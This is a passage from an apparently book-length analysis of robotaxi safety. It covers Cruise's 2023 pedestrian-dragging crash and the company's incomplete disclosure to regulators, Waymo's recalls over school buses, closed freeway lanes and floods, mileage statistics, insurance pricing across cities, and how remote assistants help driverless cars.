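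Koopman and Exponent agree that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without finding out what had happened. Koopman also thinks the car should have stayed still until a person approved further movement, because its software had tracked a pedestrian until a vehicle hit her a few feet away, and had then lost track of her.

Remote assistance workers in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over to reach a minimal risk condition. Pulling over was more dangerous than staying where it was. A short wait would have given the workers a chance to intervene, though it would also have left the car stationary in a traffic lane. Koopman suggests that public criticism of Cruise for blocking streets may have encouraged the company to make its cars move off quickly.

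### Whether Cruise had specified or tested the response

Cruise's engineers had specified an emergency stop for a frontal collision with a pedestrian, but there is much less sign that they had specified how a car should recognise a person underneath it. The day after the crash, safety and engineering staff asked the company's leaders whether to ground the fleet until they could improve the cars' ability to do this.

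Of the four ways to miss a failure described earlier, the crash best fits the one in which a test covers the right situation but models it inaccurately. Suppose a simulated car hits a pedestrian head-on and the simulator gives the collision subsystem the true point of impact. The software would choose an emergency stop and pass the test. To expose the fault, the simulator would have to model a body lying too low for the lidar to detect properly and include the map error. This explanation is an inference, because neither investigation describes how Cruise had tested its post-collision software before October 2023.

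How seriously Cruise took such situations may also have mattered. Its staff called the sequence that led to the first impact "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical", and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, called the crash an "edge case". Koopman replies that developers' intuitions about which scenarios are reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering. The sequence was rare, but the fault in the collision subsystem did not depend on the Nissan's involvement, because someone who had tripped or collapsed in the road could have ended up in the same position in front of the car.

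After the crash, Cruise searched its past driving data and ran extensive simulations of similar circumstances. It told NHTSA that this took about three weeks because the circumstances were rare. Cruise then wrote a software update and said that the car would have stayed still on 2 October if it had been running the new software. As with Uber's simulation after the Tempe crash, this is evidence only that engineers had fixed a known fault.

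### What Cruise told regulators

At 3:45 a.m. on 3 October, a Cruise manager told colleagues on the company's chat system that the car had moved with the woman underneath it. More than 100 employees had received this information before that day's meetings with regulators. Notes from a preparatory meeting describe the movement as the "Biggest issue candidly".

Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging to NHTSA or the California DMV. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise planned to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging and then answer questions, but a poor internet connection interrupted the video. NHTSA's staff did not see all of it in the meeting. The DMV's staff said the video they saw had ended at the car's first stop, and Quinn Emanuel could not establish for certain which version Cruise had played. City transport, police and fire officials watched the full video without interruption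 that afternoon and immediately asked why the car had moved again.

Cruise also left the dragging out of the written reports it filed with NHTSA one day and ten days after the crash, although NHTSA requires companies to describe what happened before, during and after a crash. A paralegal prepared both reports with little supervision from the company's lawyers. Cruise first included the dragging in a report on 3 November, after its parent company, General Motors (GM), had urged it to. Cruise's press staff had also kept telling journalists that the car stopped immediately after the impact, even hours after senior colleagues learned otherwise.

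Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and bad judgement, including being preoccupied with correcting news stories that had left out the Nissan. It found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators, noting that Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video within hours. But some employees recalled that a colleague had been relieved when the DMV failed to notice the dragging. Quinn Emanuel was also working for Cruise and GM, and it interviewed no regulators.

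Federal prosecutors took a harsher view than Quinn Emanuel. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the company accepted responsibility in November 2024 for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. This admission considerably weakens Quinn Emanuel's account, although the charge covers the written report, and a company that settles may accept wording it would have contested at trial.

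The omission also matters for anyone who uses crash reports to judge safety. Readers of the first two reports would have had no reason to suspect that the car had made the woman's injuries worse, although a count of crashes would still have included the collision. Cruise later reviewed its earlier reports and amended four of them to add necessary details about the automated system's role or performance, according to an NHTSA consent order.

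### The end of the service

The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. In its order, the DMV said that the car's behaviour raised concerns about how Cruise's other driverless vehicles would respond to incidents involving pedestrians, and that Cruise's failure to disclose the dragging had made it harder to assess the vehicles' safety. Koopman thinks that this failure, more than the crash itself, was arguably the main reason Cruise had to shut down.

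Cruise paused driverless operations nationwide on 26 October and recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems in early November. On 14 December it announced it would cut 24% of its staff. In a statement accompanying the two investigations, Cruise said nine people, including leaders from its legal, government affairs and safety teams, had left in December because of its response to the crash. The chief executive, the chief product officer and the head of communications had also left.

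Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a civil penalty of $1.5 million, Fortune (2024) reported on 30 September 2024. The criminal case added $500,000 and a three-year agreement under which prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks the terms. The California Public Utilities Commission fined the company $112,500 in a settlement, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. These penalties total about $2.1 million.

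In December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business and concentrate on driver assistance for private cars. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service, so the crash was probably only part of the reason. Cruise had not resumed driverless rides by then.

### What one crash can show about a fleet

Cruise described the crash as its first pedestrian injury in over five million miles of driving. One event is too few to estimate a rate precisely. If such injuries happen independently and at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval for the average distance between them runs from 900,000 to about 200 million miles. The choice of category also matters, because Cruise picked pedestrian injuries after one had occurred. A count of all injuries would have included a passenger hurt that August, when a Cruise car collided with a fire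 engine.

In a document that NHTSA published with the recall, Cruise estimated that a collision involving the faulty subsystem and a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles on average. At one per 10 million miles, the chance of at least one such collision in the first five million miles was about 39%. At one per 100 million it was 5%, so the crash fits the more pessimistic end of the range better. If all 950 cars had driven 100 miles a day, they would have covered 10 million miles in 15 weeks and 100 million in just under three years.

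Neither the crash nor this estimate is enough to compare Cruise with human drivers. That would take a count, over far more miles, of all the harm its cars caused, including harm from faults nobody had found yet. It would also need to include the crashes its cars avoided that a human driver would not have.

The crash was much better evidence of a defect. One person's driving mistake is weak evidence about other drivers, but every car in Cruise's driverless fleet ran software with the same collision subsystem, and the recall report listed 100% of the systems as affected. On 3 October, Vogt and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided to keep the cars on the road because they thought the evidence was too weak to justify a shutdown, given the fleet's overall record. That record, at five million miles, was too short to support their decision. Their engineers had also just shown them that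 a car had driven on with a person underneath it, and any of the other cars might have done the same after a similar collision.

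## Recalls: the situations the road exposed and whether the repairs held

A defect in driving software usually affects a company's whole driverless fleet, as the fault behind the Cruise dragging did, so the company recalls every car at once. The reports it files with NHTSA are the best public list of situations that its testing missed. They also include the date of each repair, so outsiders can check whether the same kind of failure happened again. Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after one repair and kept entering closed freeway lanes after another.

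### How a software recall works

A manufacturer that reports a safety defect to NHTSA must also fix it free of charge. The report gives the number of vehicles, the share with the defect (usually 100% for driving software), what goes wrong, how the company found out and what it will do about it. NHTSA gives the recall a number, checks the report for missing information and publishes it.

The owner of an ordinary car then gets a letter and takes the car to a dealer. Waymo owns all its cars and updates them itself, so it has nobody to notify and has often finished the repair before filing anything. In its 2025 recall over gates and chains, for example, it had repaired all 1,212 vehicles by 26 December 2024, according to NHTSA. A recall of thousands of robotaxis therefore rarely takes thousands of cars off the road.

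If no repair is ready, the company can report an interim remedy, which for a driverless car usually means keeping it out of the situation that prompted the recall. Waymo did this for flooded roads in 2026, and NHTSA told it to file an amended report describing the final remedy.

The published reports contain little evidence that a repair works. Waymo describes its testing of the school-bus repair only as "successful validation". NHTSA can examine a repair afterwards by opening a recall query. It asks the company for data and may then seek a new or wider recall.

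### What made the situations hard

The table lists ten of the recalls that Cruise and Waymo have filed.

| Filed | Company and situation | Vehicles | Known events | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Cruise: articulated bus | 300 | One collision | Software |
| November 2023 | Cruise: person under the car | 950 | One dragging | Software |
| February 2024 | Waymo: pickup truck under tow | 444 | Two collisions with the same truck | Software |
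| June 2024 | Waymo: utility pole in an alley | 672 | One collision | Software and map |
| May 2025 | Waymo: gates and chains | 1,212 | 16 collisions | Software |
| December 2025 | Waymo: stopped school buses | 3,067 | 12 citations, no collisions | Software |
| May 2026 | Waymo: flooded roads | 3,791 | One car entered floodwater | Interim limits on where and when cars drive |
| June 2026 | Waymo: freeway construction zones | 3,871 | At least 13 entries | Software, closure data and remote assistance |
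| November 2026 | Waymo: closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 11 entries, no collisions | Interim halt to freeway driving |
| November 2026 | Waymo: manual traffic control | 4,488 | One collision | Software |

Reports of the last two recalls give different vehicle counts. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* passes on a count of 3,871, the figure from the June recall. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, draws on the new recall documents and gives 4,488, apparently the entire driverless fleet.

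In March 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco was behind an articulated bus, which has two sections connected by a flexible joint. The rear section blocked the car's view of the front section. Cruise said the car braked too late because its software had predicted the bus's movement from the front section, which it could no longer see.

The pickup truck in Phoenix was being towed backwards, at an angle across two lanes. Waymo's software misjudged where it would go because it was not moving in the direction it pointed. One Waymo car hit the truck, and another hit it a few minutes later. In the third case, the utility pole stood at road level in an alley with no kerb. Waymo said its software had assigned the pole a low damage score, and the map didn't mark a hard edge to the road. A chain is a simpler problem because it is thin and hangs across what otherwise looks like open road.

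NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted, describes an empty car that came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove in. Waymo had designed its cars to operate in all rain, so this situation was within their operational design domain. On the day of the incident, Waymo began keeping its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding.

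Hardly any of these situations involved a rare object. Any large set of driving data includes buses, pickup trucks and poles, but in these cases they were arranged unusually or the software gave them the wrong priority. The car that drove into floodwater had already detected the water, so more pictures of floods wouldn't necessarily have helped.

### School buses

When children get on or off an American school bus, the driver switches on flashing red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. Other drivers must stop and wait until the arm folds back. Every state has a law against passing the bus.

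On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street to the right of a stopped school bus. It stopped, then turned across the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and drove down the other side past the extended stop arm. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. In the opening summary, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA judged that earlier incidents were likely, partly because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

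Waymo soon found a cause, which it described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long included a feature to keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles, such as public and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that change, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way.

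Both parts of this fault were reasonable on their own. A car should avoid blocking a bus, and better predictions usually improve driving. Together they made the car's effort to avoid blocking a bus dangerous, even though school buses are common and Waymo's cars had encountered them for years. This shows why a software update weakens the evidence from miles driven before it.

Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October. On 30 October, the company's Field Safety Committee decided to release a correction before the next regular update, and the cars received it between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritised getting out of a bus's way over staying stopped for its stop arm. On 2 December, a separate Safety Board decided on a recall, after also reviewing how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Waymo reported 12 citations related to the behaviour, the last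 on 14 November, and no collisions. It added that the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus.

The school district in Austin, Texas, disputed that the repair was enough. It had recorded 19 violations since the start of the school year, and in one a car stopped briefly, then moved off while a student was crossing, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Five violations were in November and another was on 1 December, two weeks after Waymo finished the update, as CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* reports. The district asked Waymo to stop operating on school-day mornings and afternoons. Waymo replied that its fixes were sufficient and it wouldn't suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

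More violations followed. Slashdot's *Waymo is Having a Hard Time Stopping For School Buses*, a summary of reporting by The Verge, put Austin's total at 24 or more by February 2026. That is at least five more in about seven school weeks, compared with 19 in roughly the first 15 weeks. The weekly rate was lower, but the counts are too small to tell whether the repair partly worked or the drop was due to chance.

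The district also tried to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses, but a March 2026 Wired article reports that this didn't work. Koopman cites the attempt as an example of training that fails to correct a known edge case.

One incident in this period was largely unrelated to the August release. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes an empty Waymo car in Austin on the morning of 12 January. The car was travelling in the opposite direction to a school bus that was loading students, and it was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

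In this case the software stopped correctly and detected that it needed help, but a person gave it the wrong answer. Five human drivers also passed the bus, one of them directly behind the Waymo car. That doesn't excuse Waymo, but it suggests that Waymo would look better in a fair comparison with human drivers than in a list of its violations alone.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles. It said most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo had finished installing the repair. NHTSA will use the query to assess whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It has kept the total number of incidents confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out, so "most" could mean anything from just over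 half to nearly all.

Waymo answered that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". That record is encouraging if it holds, because the period includes the start of a new school year. But a citation requires someone to record the violation and the authorities to act on it, so some violations may have gone uncited.

### Closed freeway lanes

Construction zones can be hard for driverless cars because lanes, cones and signs change quickly, as Knutsson notes in *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. In April and May 2026, Waymo robotaxis drove into freeway roadworks in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area.

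| 2026 | Known entries into closed lanes | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six in Phoenix, past signs for closed ramps | Restricted freeway driving, then improved its handling of closures |
| 18 May | Seven in the San Francisco Bay Area, between cones | Restricted freeway driving again, updated the software from 16 June and returned to freeways from 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight | Updated the software on 6 November |
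| 9 November | Three on US 101 near Burlingame | Halted freeway driving nationwide and filed another recall |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), another of Waymo's filings, describes the events in April and May. In Phoenix, the cars failed to recognise signs marking a closed ramp. The construction was planned in advance, so better information about closures could have kept the cars away. Waymo concentrated on improving that information in its first response in April.

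The Bay Area cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding another freeway hazard, or both. In the second case, a car might treat a slow lorry as the greater danger and move into the closed lane because it is empty. The Washington Times (2026) quotes a passenger, Elliot Slade, who said his car behaved erratically as it approached a lane merge.

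Waymo decided on 8 June to conduct a recall. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car down when it might be inside one. It also improved the car's response to emergency vehicles there. Waymo added better information about planned closures and made remote assistants better able to help a car that had entered one. The cars began returning to freeways nine days after Waymo started installing the software, and the whole driverless fleet had it by 29 June.

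The entries began again in October. Citing the later recall filing, Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* at least eight between 1 October and 6 November, involving both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's driving system. On 6 November, Waymo updated the software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three of its cars drove into lanes on US 101 that workers had closed with cones.

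The next day, according to Rivers, a Waymo car tried to overtake highway patrol officers during a traffic break, in which police vehicles form a moving roadblock to slow everyone behind them. The car briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way.

### The November freeway ban and the two recalls

The California DMV's order took effect on 11 November and barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. A DMV spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, told KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* that the cars posed an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working. He said the latest incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrections in response to the events of 18 May. The attempt to pass the traffic break also contributed to the decision. The ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has taken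 effective corrective action.

The following week, Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes two recalls that Waymo filed on 19 November. One covers cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. At the end of November, Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy, so the interim repair was to stay off freeways.

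The recall for manual traffic control concerns intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision involving a Waymo car that had been obeying an officer's directions until something temporarily hid the officer. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, before it filed the recall. The public description doesn't explain how losing sight of the officer led to the collision. A human driver who has just seen an officer signal "stop" generally remembers it when a lorry passes between them, but the software apparently needed an update to do the same. Software that lost track of a person or a vehicle also contributed to the Uber crash, the Cruise crash and the German van's disengagements.

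Waymo called the recalls standard steps in its approach to safety and said it had no reports of collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events. It also says its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on comparable roads, a claim based on its whole crash record, not on these incidents.

The absence of injuries is weak evidence that entering a closed lane is safe. If the 11 entries in the November recall were independent and equally dangerous, seeing no collisions would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision rate as high as about one in four entries. Koopman argues more generally that a potentially severe event is a safety problem even when nobody gets hurt, because good luck doesn't last as a fleet grows. This seems right for construction zones, where the people at risk are on foot and may have only cones between them and the traffic.

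The entries also cluster by date. Across April, May and November, 15 of the 24 known entries happened on three days. A closure that confuses one car may confuse the next, since both run the same software. Counting each car as a separate event overstates the number of different mistakes, but it reflects the danger of several cars repeating the same mistake, which human drivers do less often. Companies can reduce this danger by warning the rest of the fleet after the first car goes wrong. On 9 November, either no such warning went out or it came too late for two of the cars.

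### Why a repair may not hold

A company repairs the failures it knows about, but the category that matters may be wider. The June recall covered cars entering freeway construction zones, and by November Waymo was recalling the cars over closed freeway lanes in general. A traffic break doesn't fit neatly into either of the November recalls as Waymo describes them, because it happens on a freeway rather than at an intersection, and the lanes the officers block may have no cones or signs. In all these cases, somebody has temporarily changed the rules of the road. People can apply that idea to arrangements they have never seen, but a developer has to find out by experience how far its software generalises.

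The same mismatch affects the school-bus case. Waymo's recall covered one mechanism, in which a car stopping for a bus moved off because it appeared to be in the way. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo during the first investigation, defined the problem much more broadly, to include passing a school bus whenever its stop arm is out. The repair could therefore have worked as intended while violations continued for other reasons, such as a remote assistant's mistake.

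In Atlanta, too, some violations may have had other causes. The city's schools recorded nine from May 2025 to January 2026, according to Education Week (2026). The mechanism in the recall can't explain any that happened before the August release. The dates of the individual incidents would show whether any did.

A learned system may also fail to change in the way its developers want. In traditional software, an engineer can find the faulty rule and rewrite it. In a neural network, the behaviour is spread over a huge number of parameters, so the engineer has to choose new training examples without knowing whether they will change the right thing. Koopman speculates that end-to-end learning, which produces sophisticated behaviour with less engineering, can make unwanted behaviour even harder to remove. Waymo's filings neither confirm nor refute this. The school-bus filing describes a conflict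 between two priorities, which sounds more like something an engineer could adjust directly. On the public evidence, a category that was too narrow explains more of Waymo's trouble than difficulty in retraining a network.

Repairs can also introduce new faults, because each one changes the software. The school-bus fault came from an update that was presumably meant to improve the cars' driving. Rerunning old scenarios on the new version would have caught the fault only if one of them included a car waiting for a school bus that it seemed to be blocking.

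### Why the counts need a denominator

The number of failures can also rise because the cars drive more, even if each mile is safer than before. The fleet has driven much farther since the repair than it did with the faulty release, so the repair may have lowered the rate of school-bus incidents even though NHTSA says most of them came after it.

Waymo passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week that autumn, according to NHTSA. At that rate, it would have reached roughly 136 million by the time it finished the repair in mid-November. It has now driven more than 270 million miles, about 134 million of them since the repair. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, or 18 million miles. If the repair had made no difference, and all the earlier incidents came from those nine weeks, about 88% of the incidents should have happened after the repair.

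Suppose that NHTSA counted 40 incidents.

| | 25 of 40 after the repair | 35 of 40 after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Rate before, per million miles | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Rate after, per million miles | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Change | Down by more than three quarters | Almost none |

In both cases, NHTSA could truthfully say that a majority of incidents came after the repair, even though the repair prevented most of the violations in one and had almost no effect in the other. The real count is confidential, so outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

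The best measure of this problem is the share of encounters with a stopped school bus in which the car passed it illegally. Even the number of illegal passes per mile is a poor measure, because cars meet no stopped school buses in the summer holidays, at night or on most freeways, and a city new to the service may have more bus stops on its main roads than the cities already served. NHTSA evidently had encounters in mind, since its December 2025 letter asked Waymo how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus.

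A lower rate would show that less danger remains, but NHTSA would still need to examine individual incidents to learn why they happen. A recall is supposed to remove a defect, so if the same mechanism still makes some cars drive past children, the remedy is inadequate even if this happens less often. If the remaining incidents have unrelated causes, the old repair may be sound and Waymo may need to make new ones.

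The same reasoning applies to the freeways. The number of Waymo's driverless cars grew by about 18% between the flood recall and the November recalls, which is too little to explain much by itself. But Waymo could have increased its freeway driving far more than its fleet, and the amount of night-time roadwork also varies. Eight entries would be alarming if the cars had encountered closed lanes 80 times, but rather good if they had encountered them 80,000 times. The public accounts of the recall don't give the number of encounters. They also list no entries between the return to freeways in late June and the start of October. The June repair may have worked for those three months, or the list in the November filing may simply start in October.

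A company could also use encounters to test its next repair. By the rule of three, it would need about 3,000 independent encounters without a mistake to show, with 95% confidence, that its cars enter fewer than one closed lane in 1,000. Test cars with safety drivers could collect these much faster than ordinary service would by seeking out roadworks at night. In California, the safety drivers would be mandatory because the state bans driverless testing. The encounters would have to include different layouts, with cones, barrels, arrow boards and police vehicles, because 3,000 passes by the same row of cones would reveal little about how the cars handle other layouts.

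## Operating limits and remote help: how companies contain unfamiliar situations

Until a fix is shown to work, a company can keep its cars away from the situation that caused the problem. Waymo did this with flooded roads, and California later imposed the same kind of limit on Waymo's freeway driving. But no set of limits can exclude every unfamiliar situation, so a driverless car also needs a safe way to respond when it encounters one. It usually slows down or stops and requests help from a person working remotely.

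### Limits known in advance and limits that appear mid-trip

A company applying to run a driverless taxi service in California describes its operational design domain in a statement and a map. According to Covington, the 2026 rules require a company to get a permit modification for any of seven kinds of change, including changes to the level of automation or the days of operation. Each modification adds requirements for test mileage and safety evidence.

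Software can check some of a domain's limits before a trip starts. If a trip would leave the mapped area or use a type of road that the permit doesn't cover, the routing software can refuse it or choose another route. Limits on hours can be enforced with just a clock. Weather limits are harder to check because forecasts can be wrong and somebody has to decide, for example, how many icy streets count as the widespread ice that Waymo's domain excludes.

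Other limits appear only after the car has set out. A road floods, workers close a lane, or an officer waves traffic through a red light. The car then has to recognise the change from its own sensors, which its software may be bad at. Recognising it isn't always enough, since the car that prompted Waymo's flooding recall had detected the water.

After one car meets an unfamiliar situation, a company can sometimes set an operating limit for the rest of the fleet before other cars get there, though this doesn't help the first cars to arrive. Waymo gives its cars information about planned road closures, and it can now mark a region that has lost power.

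### Narrower limits and new cities

A narrower operating domain eliminates some rare situations. A car that never uses freeways won't encounter a closed freeway lane, so its software doesn't have to handle one. But the restriction makes the service less useful and moves some of the risk elsewhere, because a robotaxi that can't use the freeway makes the same trip on city streets, which have more pedestrians and junctions.

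When a company expands into a new area, its cars face unfamiliar situations again. Koopman lists some that depend on local knowledge, including chairs that residents put out to reserve parking spaces, families walking to worship on Friday evenings, and students who run across a busy road from the bus just before lectures start. Another is the "Pittsburgh left", in which a driver turns left in front of oncoming traffic as the light goes green.

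Driving in other cities does little to reveal such local situations. Suppose a new city has 20 of them, each occurring once per 5 million miles. A fleet arriving there will at first meet new ones at a rate of four per million miles, even if it has already driven 200 million miles elsewhere. After 10 million miles in the city, the rate falls to about one per 2 million miles, according to the formula for the rate of new kinds.

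Regulators have to decide how much new evidence they need when a company expands its service. California's Public Utilities Commission requires new robotaxi companies to file a "30-day attestation", which it introduced so that a fleet would gain road experience in the state before carrying passengers. In January 2026 it asked whether companies should file another when they change their operating domain, for example by adding freeways. Waymo (2026) answered that they should not, because companies already in service have that experience and such changes are "incremental".

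Less than three months later, Waymo's cars were driving past signs for closed freeway ramps in Phoenix. An extra month of driving might well not have revealed that fault, but the fault suggests that experience on one type of road is limited evidence about another.

### Carrying a safety record to a new city

Insurers face the same problem in numerical form, since they have to set a price before a service has driven a mile in a new city. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, starts from a standard actuarial method called credibility weighting. It mixes a city's own crash rate with the average across all cities:

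estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × average rate, where Z = miles / (miles + K)

K is larger when more of the variation between cities comes from chance rather than real differences. Jang applied the method to 648 crashes that Waymo reported to NHTSA between June 2025 and April 2026, including crashes that other drivers caused.

| City | Crashes | Estimated miles (millions) | Crashes per million miles | Weight on own rate (Z) | Blended estimate |
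|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

These weights imply a K of about 56 million miles, which is how much driving a city would need before its own record counted as much as the average. None of the four cities had reached that total in this period.

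The mileage figures are the least reliable part of the table. Jang estimated each city's mileage by dividing the total according to the city's share of all the miles Waymo had driven through the end of 2025. Austin's service was newer, so its share of recent miles was probably larger than its share of all miles. If so, its real crash rate was lower than the table shows.

Jang then built a fuller model and tested whether data from three cities could predict the fourth. Assuming a single rate for every city worked very badly, especially for Phoenix. Models that allowed rates to differ between cities did much better, though part of the gain probably came from wider margins of error rather than better predictions.

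The most ambitious version measured how alike the cities were, using street layouts, census data and records of fatal crashes, and relied more on records from similar cities when making predictions for each city. It rated Boston as most like San Francisco and Denver as most like Austin. Accounting for similarity didn't improve the predictions, and Jang's simulations suggest that detecting a benefit reliably would require about 12 cities.

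Jang's forecasts for new cities need particular caution. The median forecasts are 0.68 crashes per million miles in Miami, 0.98 in Denver and 1.18 in Boston, all far below the lowest rate in the table, probably because the formula for new cities omits the effect of the software version. Including the effect for the version involved in about 99% of the crashes would multiply the forecasts by about six, to roughly 4, 6 and 7. The published 95% range for Miami is also wide, from 0.05 to 11.3, so data from four cities are a weak basis for predicting the rate in another.

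Jang also acknowledges that the similarity measure, which draws on where human drivers crash, may miss failures peculiar to driverless cars, such as those around construction zones and emergency vehicles. A city could closely resemble Phoenix on that measure but lay out its roadworks in a way that Waymo's software handles poorly.

### How a car gets help

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how they use remote assistance. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, said in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) that its assistants provide human judgement about things like an unusual road closure. If nobody responds, the lorry should still be safe because it can pull off the freeway by itself.

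Waymo's letter to Markey describes the process in more detail. Suppose a delivery van blocks a narrow street. The car's software classifies the situation as ambiguous and sends a request for help, which it may do even when it could confidently proceed. Waymo's system assigns the request to an available assistant certified for that type of question. Meanwhile, the car remains in control and keeps working on the problem, and in the vast majority of cases it finds an answer before the assistant does. If it doesn't, the assistant studies the scene and may suggest a path around the van. The software checks the suggestion against its sensor data, then follows, delays or rejects it. In one video Waymo published, a car held back from a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

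An answer takes seconds on average. Very little of that is transmission time, which Waymo puts at about 150 milliseconds one way for its American centres and 250 for those in the Philippines. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a summary of the companies' responses by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, treats these delays as a serious risk and cites research in which 300 milliseconds could make remote driving dangerous. However, that research is about steering a car remotely. When someone is answering a question, the time needed to understand the scene matters much more than a tenth of a second of transmission delay.

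Tesla, unusually, lets its remote operators drive a car themselves, at up to 10 mph and starting from a standstill. Waymo has a much more limited tool that lets a specialist prompt a stopped car to creep at 2 mph from a fast lane onto the shoulder. As of February 2026, Waymo had used it only in training.

If the connection fails, Waymo's and Zoox's cars should reach a minimal risk condition without help, typically by pulling over.

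### Koopman's four conditions

Koopman regards a robotaxi and its remote assistants as a hybrid driver, and thinks the combination is safe only if four things go right.

Remote help depends on the car's software detecting when it needs help. This is difficult because machine-learning models tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. If the software mistakes a closed lane for an open one, it doesn't send a request, and the remote assistant never learns of the problem. A company can set its software to request help more readily, but its staff then have more requests to handle.

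The assistant also needs to understand the situation, and live video may not show enough. In Koopman's example, a person lying in the road may have tripped or been hit by the car. A "road closed" sign may be a quarter of a mile behind the car, or there may be something under its wheels. The assistant might have to replay the last minute to find out.

Remote helpers also need enough time and authority to act. They can take tens of seconds or longer to understand a complicated scene while traffic keeps moving, and company policy may forbid the one action that would help, such as moving the car remotely.

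Remote assistants must make few mistakes, since the car often can't correct them. If the car requests help with a traffic light and the assistant wrongly says it isn't red, the car may accelerate into the junction. Koopman wants training, qualifications and monitoring to keep such errors rare. Waymo says it immediately decertifies an assistant who makes a mistake and requires retraining before they return to live work.

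These four conditions are more useful for slower problems, such as blocked streets, confusing signals and stationary school buses, than for sudden crashes. When a crash develops within two or three seconds, even a perfectly timed request for help would reach a person too late, so the car has to cope alone. Koopman therefore goes too far in claiming that every incident in the news is a failure of one of the four conditions.

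### How many cars each assistant covers

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles request help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret, though it said requests per mile had fallen materially over time. May Mobility said companies measure requests differently, so comparing their figures could mislead people. The history of disengagement reports supports this objection, but a common definition would solve the problem better than withholding the figures.

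According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is one assistant for about 43 cars, although some of the cars would have been parked or charging, and the 70 include specialists who deal with crashes and emergency services.

The same page gives weekly totals of 4 million miles and 400,000 rides, which come to about 340 miles and 34 rides per assistant per hour. If each answer took 30 seconds and the assistants never rested, they could answer one request for every three miles driven. The real rate is presumably much lower, but we can't calculate it from the staffing figures alone. Waymo's fleet has since grown by about half, and the company has not announced a new staffing figure.

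The average number of cars per assistant also matters less than the number that need help at the same moment. One assistant for every 43 cars may be enough if the cars' problems are unrelated, but could be far too few if they all have the same problem at once.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point.

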